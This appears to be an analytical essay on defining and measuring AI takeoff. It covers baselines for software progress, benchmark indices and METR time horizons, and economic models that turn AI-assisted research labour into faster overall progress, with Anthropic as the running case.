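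Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects a long delay between AI advances in the lab and their effects on the economy. In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that no milestone an AI company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work. Better models first have to become useful products, then early users have to learn to work with them, and finally whole organisations have to change. Narayanan thinks the last stage takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

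Narayanan's main example is the electrification of factories. Owners at first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The benefits came when they rearranged the factory around the assembly line, which they could do because electricity can go wherever a machine needs it. This took 40 years, because it also required new ways of training and hiring workers and new labour laws.

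Electrification is a good reason to doubt that a superhuman AI researcher would transform hospitals or building sites in its first year. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which can put a new model to work on their own research almost at once. Davidson expected AI's impact on AI research to follow its capabilities fairly closely, but thought deployment across the rest of the economy would take about ten years. Narayanan also allows that recursive self-improvement could break past patterns. An AI company could therefore pass a 2.5-times threshold in a year when most workplaces changed little, without contradicting Narayanan's argument.

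### One history with four starting dates

Suppose events unfold as follows, with "year 1" as the first year of interest.

| Date | Event | Definition of takeoff that it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks | Share of work |
| October, year 1 | AI makes the leading company's software progress 2.5 times as fast | Rate of software progress |
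| August, year 2 | The company has an automated coder | Capability milestone |
| January, year 7 | Growth in world output passes 5 per cent a year | Effect on the world |

Suppose also that by January of year 4 AI could readily automate every cognitive task. By Davidson's measure of capabilities, takeoff then lasts three years and ends three years before the economic takeoff begins. By Christiano's test, it may well be slow. If output grows by 12, 20, 35 and 60 per cent in years 8 to 11, it almost triples over those four years. If it then doubles within a single year for the first time in year 12, the takeoff counts as slow, but nobody would know this until year 12.

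The order could easily be different. If companies train their models mainly for AI research, software progress could pass 2.5 times its old rate, and the automated coder could arrive, before AI could do a fifth of the work in the wider economy. Progress can also cross a rate threshold well before AI reaches a milestone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own twofold threshold for overall progress, while the AI Futures Project did not expect a superhuman AI researcher until the following year.

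The rate of software progress is the best measure for an AI company that has to decide when to tighten its security or slow down. The company has the data, and a faster rate directly shortens the time it has to prepare for the next model. In the imagined history, this threshold is crossed ten months before the automated coder arrives. It would be of little help to a government planning for unemployment, because it doesn't measure jobs outside the company.

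The share of work AI could do is more useful to that government, though it is hard to measure. Retraining programmes and changes to schools take years, so officials need to know what AI could do before employers act on it. They could estimate this one occupation at a time, without needing a precise date for the 20 per cent point.

Rules about human supervision are better tied to capability milestones than to the speed of progress. For example, a requirement that people approve each major training run matters most when AI could do the research without them. It would matter then even if a chip shortage kept progress slow.

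Output growth suits decisions that depend on actual income, such as tax rates and pensions, but it would be a bad trigger for safety measures. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a "Point of No Return" after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. None of the four definitions locates it, but a government that waited for 5 per cent growth could easily pass that point before acting. In the imagined history, growth reaches 5 per cent three years after AI becomes able to do all cognitive work, and Davidson thinks AI at that level could very likely disempower humanity permanently.

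## The baseline: how fast software improves without AI's help

A forecaster who says that software now improves 2.5 times faster than before has to know the earlier rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about governments' ability to restrain AI, reports that published estimates range from a 3-fold to a 60-fold gain a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, simulated AI progress many times under different assumptions. Uncertainty about the baseline rate affected whether progress became self-sustaining more than all the other unknowns combined.

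### Two ways to estimate the rate

One way to measure software progress is to pick a fixed level of performance and track how much training compute a model needs to reach it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of matching GPT-2 at predicting text. The training compute needed to do this fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

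There is much less data on leading models. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, but used a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would come to 244 million-fold a year, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats as an obvious outlier. Comparing models released years apart gives a more believable estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on a test of general knowledge, which suggests a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year.

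The other method starts with the growth in capability and subtracts what the extra compute would have achieved by itself. Whatever remains counts as software progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + software quality

The number k is how much capability increases for a given proportional increase in compute. The estimate of k comes from comparing large and small models in the same family. The developer trained these with the same methods and data, so only compute could explain the difference in capability. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. On the same scale, the software quality of leading models rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

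The result depends heavily on k, because if extra compute adds little capability, better software has to account for more of the growth. Using the Llama 2 models alone gave an estimated gain of 4-fold a year, while using the Llama 3.1 models gave 20-fold.

### The main estimates

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still used 3-fold a year for their own calculations, a figure from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that covered only pretraining. Cunningham's group also lists a 2025 estimate of 3.5-fold by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, and Epoch AI's 10-fold from February 2026. The 10-fold figure is Anson Ho's best guess for all kinds of training, and he says it might change from one day to the next.

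The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with dangers from AI. The paper uses the fixed-score method at many scores and averages the results. One weighted average gives 60-fold a year, but the median is 16-fold, and Epoch AI lists the overall guess as 20-fold.

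*The Price of Progress* (2025) measures progress by price instead of training compute. The price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. These figures reflect the cost of running models, which can improve at a different rate from training efficiency.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain in a year | Range | Gain in a year at 2.5 times the speed |
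|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 316-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, December 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 88-fold |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with earlier models | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | about 1,800-fold |
| *The Price of Progress*, November 2025 | Running models | 3-fold | not given | 15.6-fold |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | 3.5-fold | 2 to 40 | 23-fold |
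| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 15.6-fold |

Against a 10-fold baseline, the 15.6-fold gain that meets the threshold at 3-fold a year would be a speed-up of only 1.2.

Taking the baseline from one study and the current rate from another can also produce a false speed-up. Comparing the 3-fold estimate from 2024 with the 10-fold estimate from 2026 would give a speed-up of 2.1 (ln 10 ÷ ln 3), even if only the method had changed. The ranges are so wide that any serious test has to measure both periods the same way.

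### Why the estimates differ

Some improvements help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of language model that preceded it, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. They extrapolated that it would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10^23, the scale of a recent large model. The switch to transformers accounted for 72 per cent of the total gain (on a logarithmic scale), and most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

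If this is right, much of what looks like steady software progress came from applying two old ideas at ever larger scale. Software progress would then slow if compute stopped growing, even with the same researchers working just as hard. But the extrapolation covers five powers of ten, so the exact numbers deserve little trust.

Better data may explain a lot of the rest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so at a 10-fold improvement a year, it should be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that the differences in the models' design could produce a gain that large. Developers now filter their data much more carefully, and they often train on text written by other AI models.

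That last practice can make software progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training compute, but that 3 per cent excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Estimates like MIRI's, which measure how little compute developers need to match older models, are especially prone to this problem because those developers can learn from a better model, while a company at the frontier has none to learn from.

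Reasoning training widens the disagreement further. Companies publish little about how much compute it uses, so most estimates largely leave it out. Yet on some science and mathematics tests, the early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency.

Secrecy affects even the simplest calculations, because outsiders have had to guess the training compute of most leading models since 2024. MIRI's estimate omits proprietary models whose compute is too uncertain. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author says this probably makes the result too low. Some statistical studies assume that all companies have equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could distort one study's growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

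### How ECI puts models on one scale

The residual method needs a single measure of capability that works for both old and new models. An ordinary benchmark can't provide one, because weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) solves this by combining many benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues' method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve in α(C − D). It is 50 per cent when capability equals difficulty, approaching 100 per cent as capability rises above difficulty and 0 as it falls below. The method then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. The original study used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models with scores on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so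 the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), so a doubling adds about 4.5 points. If better software has the same effect as more compute, then:

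points per year = 6.5 × (ln of yearly software gain + ln of yearly compute gain)

Suppose a company's software improves 3-fold a year and its training compute grows 4-fold. Its models gain about 16 points a year. Now suppose they start gaining 32. The doubled slope has several possible explanations:

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly gain in software efficiency | Speed-up factor for software |
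|---|---|---|
| 4-fold, as before | 36-fold | 3.3 |
| 16-fold | 9-fold | 2 |
| 48-fold | 3-fold, as before | 1 |

So a doubled slope means doubled software progress only if the growth rate of compute has doubled too. No company could sustain 48-fold growth for long, but one unusually large training run can raise the index for a while. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests this may explain Mythos. If so, Anthropic's later models might return to a slower pace.

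Companies also differ in how fast their compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. If their training compute grew at those rates, Anthropic's models would gain almost 2 more points a year than OpenAI's, even if both companies' software improved equally fast.

Measured progress also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the gap between the two subjects equals about five months of progress. Epoch AI also found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Developers hadn't focused their training on that kind of task. An index can therefore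 rise faster because companies have focused their training on the skills it covers.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizons avoid arbitrary units. METR pays skilled people to do a task and records how long they take, then has each AI model attempt the same task several times. METR fits a curve to the results to show how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. GPT-5's horizon is a little over two hours. Of the tasks near that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

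The two measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability score predicted most of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon, so a steady climb on the index corresponds to a time horizon that doubles at regular intervals. But time horizons, like the index, rise with compute as well as software. The tasks used to measure them are also tidy. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that METR rated its longer tasks at 3.2 out of 16 for messiness on average, while writing a good research paper would rate at least 9.

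METR has also had to revise the trend. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent. The trend became steeper because estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024.

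The first of these changes makes progress look 1.26 times as fast, even though METR was measuring mostly the same models. Partly because of this revision, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. A forecaster who kept a baseline from the old tasks but measured new models on the new tasks would mistake the change in tasks for an acceleration.

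### A fixed baseline and a moving one

Suppose a company promises to tighten its security when software progress reaches 2.5 times "the current rate". The baseline is fixed if "current" always refers to the year of the promise. But if the company updates the baseline each year, it will include whatever help AI gave the year before.

Imagine that software efficiency triples in year 0 and that the speed of progress then rises by 40 per cent every year.

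| Year | Gain in software efficiency that year | Speed relative to year 0 | Speed relative to the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold | 1 | – |
| 1 | 4.7-fold | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 8.6-fold | 1.96 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 20-fold | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 68-fold | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The company's speed-up factor passes 2.5 in year 3 if the baseline is fixed, but never does if the baseline moves every year. By year 6, its software would improve about 3,900-fold in a year, and the speed-up factor measured against the moving baseline would still be 1.4. With a moving baseline, the threshold is reached only if progress accelerates 2.5 times within a single year, so a company could go through an entire takeoff without triggering its own rule.

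A fixed baseline still has to rise as the company adds staff and chips, or the company could eventually cross the threshold through growth alone. It should never rise because of better AI tools.

### Which years to use

Ideally, the baseline would come from years when AI contributed nothing to AI research. If AI already made progress 1.2 times as fast in the baseline year, a company moving at 2.5 times the baseline rate is moving at 3 times the speed it would have without AI. Todd thought 1.2 was about right for spring 2026. METR thinks AI had roughly doubled the speed at Anthropic by October 2026. If the baseline came from a year with that doubling, a company would have to reach 5 times its speed without AI to move at 2.5 times the baseline.

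This suggests using the years up to 2024. When Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. But most of the years up to 2024 came before reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year, 2.3 times as fast, for models with it. If the older trend is the baseline, reasoning models would take a company most of the way to a threshold of 2.5 on the index, even though people could have developed them without AI's help.

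Progress since reasoning models appeared may be misleadingly fast as a baseline. *METR Time Horizons* argues that companies could expand reinforcement learning, the main method for training reasoning models, very quickly while it used only a small part of their compute, but can't keep up that pace once it uses a large part. It therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, though progress in Anthropic's models has sped up since then.

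A reasonable compromise is to fix the baseline at September 2024 to August 2025, from OpenAI's first reasoning models to GPT-5. Reasoning training was already part of normal progress, and AI's help was probably still small. But only six models set a new ECI record in that time, so the baseline would have a wide margin of error. Using 2025 and 2026 together would give more data, but AI's contribution would no longer be small enough to ignore.

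### How long it takes to notice

Even with a good baseline, a speed-up is hard to recognise while it is happening. Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting one on simulated data. When every developer's models began to improve twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two to three months. But it also produced false positives in 38 per cent of the simulations that had no acceleration.

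False alarms at that rate make a single detection weak evidence. Suppose the speed of progress doubled on 10 out of 100 occasions, and the method caught all 10. It would also give about 34 false alarms on the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Noisier data also delay detection, which took about four times as long with eight times as much noise. When the team applied the method to real models, they found that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024. This did not count as a detection because they had set the cut-off at 2.

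Software progress at 2.5 times the old rate would be harder to see than a doubling of the index's slope. In the earlier example, where training compute grows 4-fold a year, the faster progress would raise the slope only 1.7-fold, from 16 points a year to 27. After three months, the best model would be less than 3 points above the old trend, while Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for a single leading model, GPT-5.5 Pro, extends about 3 points in either direction.

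Models also come out at irregular intervals. GPT-4 held the top position on ECI from March 2023 to the end of February 2024, the longest run of any model according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Four models then set new records in less than four months. An observer might therefore have concluded in February that progress had stopped and in June that it had taken off.

Time horizons can take even longer to show a change. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and it skips some models. In May 2026 it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks that were hard enough for the best models (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

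Every month, a company could measure how much compute its newest methods need to match an older model, at several scales, and compare the result with the same test a year earlier. This would avoid the problems caused by irregular public releases and changing benchmarks. It would still miss gains that appear only in the largest training runs, which are too expensive to repeat every month.

If software is improving at 2.5 times the old rate and a company takes six months to confirm it, software will make as much progress in that time as it would have made in 15 months at the old rate. With a baseline of 3-fold a year, software becomes almost 4 times as efficient during those six months, compared with 1.7 times at the old rate. Confirming the speed-up in three months would halve the delay but produce more false alarms. A company could reduce the harm from both delay and false alarms by taking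 less disruptive precautions, such as closer monitoring of its internal models, at the first sign of a speed-up, and saving more disruptive ones, such as a pause in training, until it has confirmed the speed-up.

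## How faster research work becomes faster progress

In the same month, AI could make a company's coding 10 times as fast, its researchers' work about 6 times as fast, its software progress 2.5 times as fast, and its overall AI progress twice as fast. The speed-up shrinks at each step because each step also depends on another input that doesn't speed up as much.

| What speeds up | Speed-up factor | Why the next figure is smaller |
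|---|---|---|
| Coding | 10 | Researchers' other work becomes only about 4.5 times as fast |
| All research work (labour uplift) | 6.25 | Experiment compute grows no faster than before |
| Software progress | 2.5 | Training compute grows no faster than before |
| Overall progress | 2 | |

A company that compared its coding speed with a threshold for overall progress would overstate its speed-up fivefold.

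### From software progress to overall progress

Overall progress here means growth in effective compute. Let s be software's share of that growth (in logarithms) in the baseline period, so that training compute supplies the remaining 1 − s. If software progress becomes m times as fast while compute keeps growing at its old rate, then:

overall speed-up = (1 − s) + s × m

With m = 2.5 and s = 1/2, the overall speed-up is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75. With s = 2/3, it is exactly 2.

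Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes that software supplied half of recent progress, so s is 0.5. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, puts the share at about two thirds. The share can also be calculated from the baseline growth rates. If software efficiency triples each year while compute grows 4-fold, s is ln 3 ÷ ln 12, or 0.44, and software progress at 2.5 times the old rate makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software efficiency instead grows 10-fold a year, s is 0.62 and the overall speed-up is 1.9. So the large disagreement about the baseline rate of software progress changes the overall speed-up fairly little.

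Overall progress would be twice as fast if software progress sped up by a factor of m = 1 + 1/s, where s is software's share of overall progress. That factor is 3 if the share is one half and 2.5 if it is two thirds.

Software's share of growth, s, has to be measured in the baseline period, because it rises as software progress speeds up. In the example with s = 1/2, software supplies 71 per cent of the growth once m reaches 2.5. Using 71 per cent in the formula would give an overall speed-up of 2.1 instead of 1.75.

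The formula also assumes that training compute keeps growing. If that growth stopped, only the s × m term would remain, so with s = 1/2, software progress at 2.5 times its old rate would make overall progress only 1.25 times as fast. Forethought's model holds compute fixed, so three years of overall progress in one year requires six years of software progress. Researchers in a small survey guessed that full automation would make AI progress 5 times as fast, which Forethought converted to 10 times for software. With compute still growing, the software figure would have been 9. The assumption about compute makes a proportionally larger difference for smaller speed-ups. To double overall progress, software progress must be 4 times as fast if compute has stopped growing, but only 3 times as fast if it hasn't.

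### From research work to software progress

Researchers improve software by having ideas and testing them, which takes both labour and experiment compute. A simple way to combine the two is a formula that economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function:

software speed-up = (labour uplift)^a × (experiment compute ÷ baseline path)^(1 − a)

The "baseline path" is the experiment compute the company would have had if its supply had kept growing at the old rate. The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. If labour and experiment compute both double, progress goes twice as fast. With equal weights (a = 1/2), doubling labour alone makes progress only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as fast.

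If experiment compute stays on its baseline path, the second factor is 1. Software progress at 2.5 times the old rate then requires a labour uplift of 2.5², or 6.25.

Nobody knows the right weight. Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55, with 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Greenblatt and Mallen guess that researchers would work 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a weight of 0.6. The weight can also be estimated from spending. Cunningham and colleagues explain that if a company spends its research money as efficiently as possible, labour's weight equals its share of the cost. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That cost includes final training runs as well as experiments, but final runs may be a small part of it, since another estimate they cite is that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research and development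 compute for them in 2024.

| Weight of labour | Basis | Labour uplift needed for software progress at 2.5 times the old rate | Software speed-up from a labour uplift of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Greenblatt's low value | 21 | 2.0 |
| 0.33 | Salaries' share of cost | 15.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | Equal weights | 6.25 | 3.2 |
| 0.55 | Greenblatt's best guess | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| 0.6 | Greenblatt and Mallen's guess | 4.6 | 4.0 |
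| 0.7 | Greenblatt's high value | 3.7 | 5.0 |

Using Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, Kwa calculates that doubling Anthropic's research speed requires a labour uplift of about 3.5. Greenblatt says that doubling progress requires 5.3. The figures differ because Kwa's is for software progress alone, while Greenblatt's is for overall progress, which also depends on training compute and so speeds up less. Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress, so 5.3 is the relevant figure.

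Anthropic's own estimate was much higher. In the report it published with Mythos in April 2026, Anthropic said that its technical staff put their productivity gain at about 4 times on average, and that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40 times. With s = 2/3, a requirement of 40 implies a labour weight of only about 0.25. Greenblatt is very sceptical of this. With a weight of 0.55, an uplift of 40 would make software progress 7.6 times as fast and overall progress more than 5 times as fast. Greenblatt allows for the possible explanation that the survey captured people's general impressions and its figure of 4 didn't correspond to a labour uplift of 4.

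Labour uplift in these formulas means that everyone works faster, which speeds up progress much more than adding people does. In Forethought's model, researchers who think 30 times as fast make software progress 5.5 times as fast, while 30 times as many researchers make it only 2.8 times as fast. Adding researchers helps less because large groups duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. On the same assumptions, a company would need about 21 times as many researchers to match researchers who work 6.25 times as fast.

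A third quantity that people call "uplift" is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. This can be far higher than the labour uplift, because people use AI for many tasks they would never have bothered to do without it.

### Cotra's calculation

In November 2026, Cotra worked backwards through these steps, starting from METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If better software caused the doubling, software progress must have become about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it were uncertain. Assuming equal weights for labour and experiment compute, Cotra squared both ends of this range to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

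The last step allows for diminishing returns. A company that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI contributed much, growth in staff and compute made up for this and kept progress steady. Staff numbers still grow at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold progress at the new speed. Cotra thought that after several months the necessary uplift might be about 10, though it could be substantially more or less.

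Cotra compares this to a time warp in which every researcher at Anthropic thinks, reads, talks and types ten times as fast. Cotra doubts that hiring any number of people could have had the same effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that some staff informally gave a similar figure of 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

The adjustment for diminishing returns could be much larger than Cotra's. If software efficiency normally triples in a year, a company that has moved at 2.5 times that speed for six months has made 15 months of progress. Its software is then about 2.3 times as efficient as it would have been at the normal speed. In Forethought's median case, every doubling of software slows further progress by about 16 per cent if research effort stays the same. Forethought measures software efficiency somewhat differently, but applying its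 figure here raises the required uplift from 6.25 to 9.4 after six months and to 14 after a year.

The slowdown is much steeper under the rough figures of Cunningham and colleagues, who assume that research effort and software efficiency have both been tripling every year while the rate of progress stayed the same. Each tripling of efficiency would then have tripled the effort needed to keep up the pace. The required uplift would reach 32 after six months and about 170 after a year. Nobody reports an uplift anywhere near 170, so if AI did keep Anthropic's software moving at that speed for a year, either ideas are not getting harder to find that quickly or labour has more weight than Cotra assumed.

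If a company had 1.5 times as much experiment compute as on its baseline path, the requirement would fall from 6.25 to about 4.2. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, but experiment compute is a separate quantity.

### Amdahl's law

Cotra's figure of 10 applies to everything that researchers do, so reaching it would take far more than fast coding. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a job can save at most the time that part originally took.

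Suppose a research project takes 20 working days without AI, ten for coding and ten for planning, discussion and analysis. If AI makes coding 10 times faster, the coding takes one day and the project takes 11. That is a speed-up of 1.8. Even instant coding would leave ten days of other work, so the speed-up could never exceed 2. In general, if coding takes up a share f of the time and becomes k times faster:

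speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ k]

To speed up the whole project 6.25 times, the researcher has to finish it in 3.2 days. Coding takes one of those days, so the other ten days of work have to fit into 2.2 days, about 4.5 times as fast. A company whose AI helps only with coding therefore can't reach a labour uplift of 6.25 in this example, however good the AI gets at coding.

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. In practice, a researcher who can code ten times as fast will probably write more code and use it to replace some of the other work, for example by trying five versions of an idea instead of arguing about which is best. Kwa's calculation allows for this by using a Cobb-Douglas formula. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI and they now produce 8 times as much code, the formula gives equal weights to code and other work, and the labour uplift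 is √8, or about 2.8.

Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If code is a poor replacement, an eightfold increase in code means researchers code about 23 times faster but now spend only 17 per cent of their time coding. The time they save goes to other work, and the uplift is 2.75. If code is a very good replacement, researchers code only about 4 times faster but spend 95 per cent of their time coding, and the uplift is 3.1. A completely rigid mix of tasks doesn't fit the data, because code output could then have doubled at most.

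This argument relies on the count of code, and Anthropic itself wrote that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa's examples of low-value code at METR include a tool for drawing a project's dependencies and a complete redo of a project's statistics for one check. To separate such cases, a METR survey (2026) asked people how the value of their work had changed as well as its speed. After allowing for these problems, Kwa gave a central estimate of about 2.5 for the uplift from coding agents.

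Kwa's and Cotra's estimates differ greatly. With equal weights, an uplift of 2.8 makes software progress 1.7 times as fast and, with s = 2/3, overall progress about 1.45 times as fast. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Kwa used data from the second quarter of 2026 and Cotra was writing about October. Kwa also left out any help with work other than coding, but making that work 1.3 times faster would only raise the uplift from 2.8 to 3.2, still far from 10. So if Cotra is right, AI must either be helping a great deal with planning, analysis and the choice of experiments, or have improved very quickly over the summer. Otherwise, labour matters more than Cotra assumed, or AI caused less of the acceleration.

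### When labour can't replace compute

The Cobb-Douglas formula implausibly implies that enough labour can always make up for a company's shortage of experiment compute, however severe. Even brilliant researchers may reach a point where they have more good ideas than compute to test them.

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, written σ. It is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas formula and 0 if the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A more general formula covers the cases in between. With equal weights, experiment compute on its baseline path and U for the labour uplift:

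software speed-up = (½ × U^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so U^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour increases. The speed-up then approaches a ceiling of 2^(−1/ρ).

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | ρ | Labour uplift needed for software progress at 2.5 times the old rate | Highest possible software speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6.25 | No limit |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 7.7 | 32 |
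| 0.67 | −0.5 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | No uplift is enough | 2 |

With σ = 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments. If σ is below about 0.57, no labour uplift is large enough to make progress 2.5 times faster.

Some people use this to argue against a software intelligence explosion. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument that if labour and compute complement each other, AI can speed up software progress only until compute runs short. Epoch AI said it knew of no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other in AI research, but thought that evidence from other parts of the economy made some complementarity likely. As an illustration, Forethought calculates that with ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress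 only about 30 times as fast. That ceiling is far above 2.5 times, so fairly mild complementarity could rule out the most extreme forecasts but have little effect on whether progress reaches a 2.5-times threshold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how the companies' mix of labour and compute changed with the relative prices of the two. A strong shift towards whichever became cheaper would suggest that one can easily replace the other. With their basic model, they estimated σ above 1, which implies easy replacement. But when they accounted for the growing size of leading AI models, they found that labour and compute were complements.

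The second version matters because an experiment may be informative only if it is close in size to a leading model. If a company has ten times as much compute, but its models also take ten times as much compute to train, it can't run any more of these experiments than before. Anthropic likewise says it has to test promising ideas at scale before relying on them. If most important ideas need tests of this kind, extra labour will soon add little to progress.

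Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit on faster progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute, so abundant labour would not bring an enormous speed-up.

Companies could settle much of this themselves. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But asking about doubling may not reveal much, because managers can't guess precisely enough. If labour and compute have equal weights, twice the labour makes progress 1.41 times as fast when σ is 1 and 1.33 times as fast when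 σ is 0.5. Asking about ten times the labour would be more useful, because the answers would be 3.2 and 1.8.

METR's estimate for Anthropic is some evidence against the strictest bottleneck. If σ were 0.5 and experiment compute had stayed on its baseline path, AI could have doubled the speed of software progress at most. Even with s = 2/3, overall progress would then have been at most 1.67 times as fast, but METR estimated about 2. The evidence is weak because METR would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3. METR also saw no sign that a lack of experiment compute would hold Anthropic back significantly over the next 12 months. But Mowshowitz reports that METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the investigation and was not confident in the result.

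### Getting more from each experiment

Calculating a ceiling from today's experiments means assuming that researchers will keep using compute as they do now. AI can also help them learn more from the same chips, which has much the same effect as buying more chips.

A company might lose a quarter of its experiment compute to bugs and failed runs. If AI checks the code and catches problems early, the loss might fall to a tenth of the compute, which leaves 1.2 times as much useful compute. If better planning lets researchers test ideas in runs that are a third smaller, they can do 1.5 times as many. If AI also helps them drop weak ideas before testing, the share of experiments that succeed might rise from 8% to 10%, a factor of 1.25. Together, these changes would have the same effect as having 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.25 = 2.25 times as much experiment compute.

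None of the three improvements is dramatic, but together they largely remove the bottleneck. Even with σ = 0.5, researchers would have to work only 2.8 times as fast for software progress to reach 2.5 times its old rate. Without the improvements, it couldn't reach that rate however fast they worked. With σ = 1, researchers would also have to work about 2.8 times as fast. AI 2027's guesses about these savings allow for larger gains.

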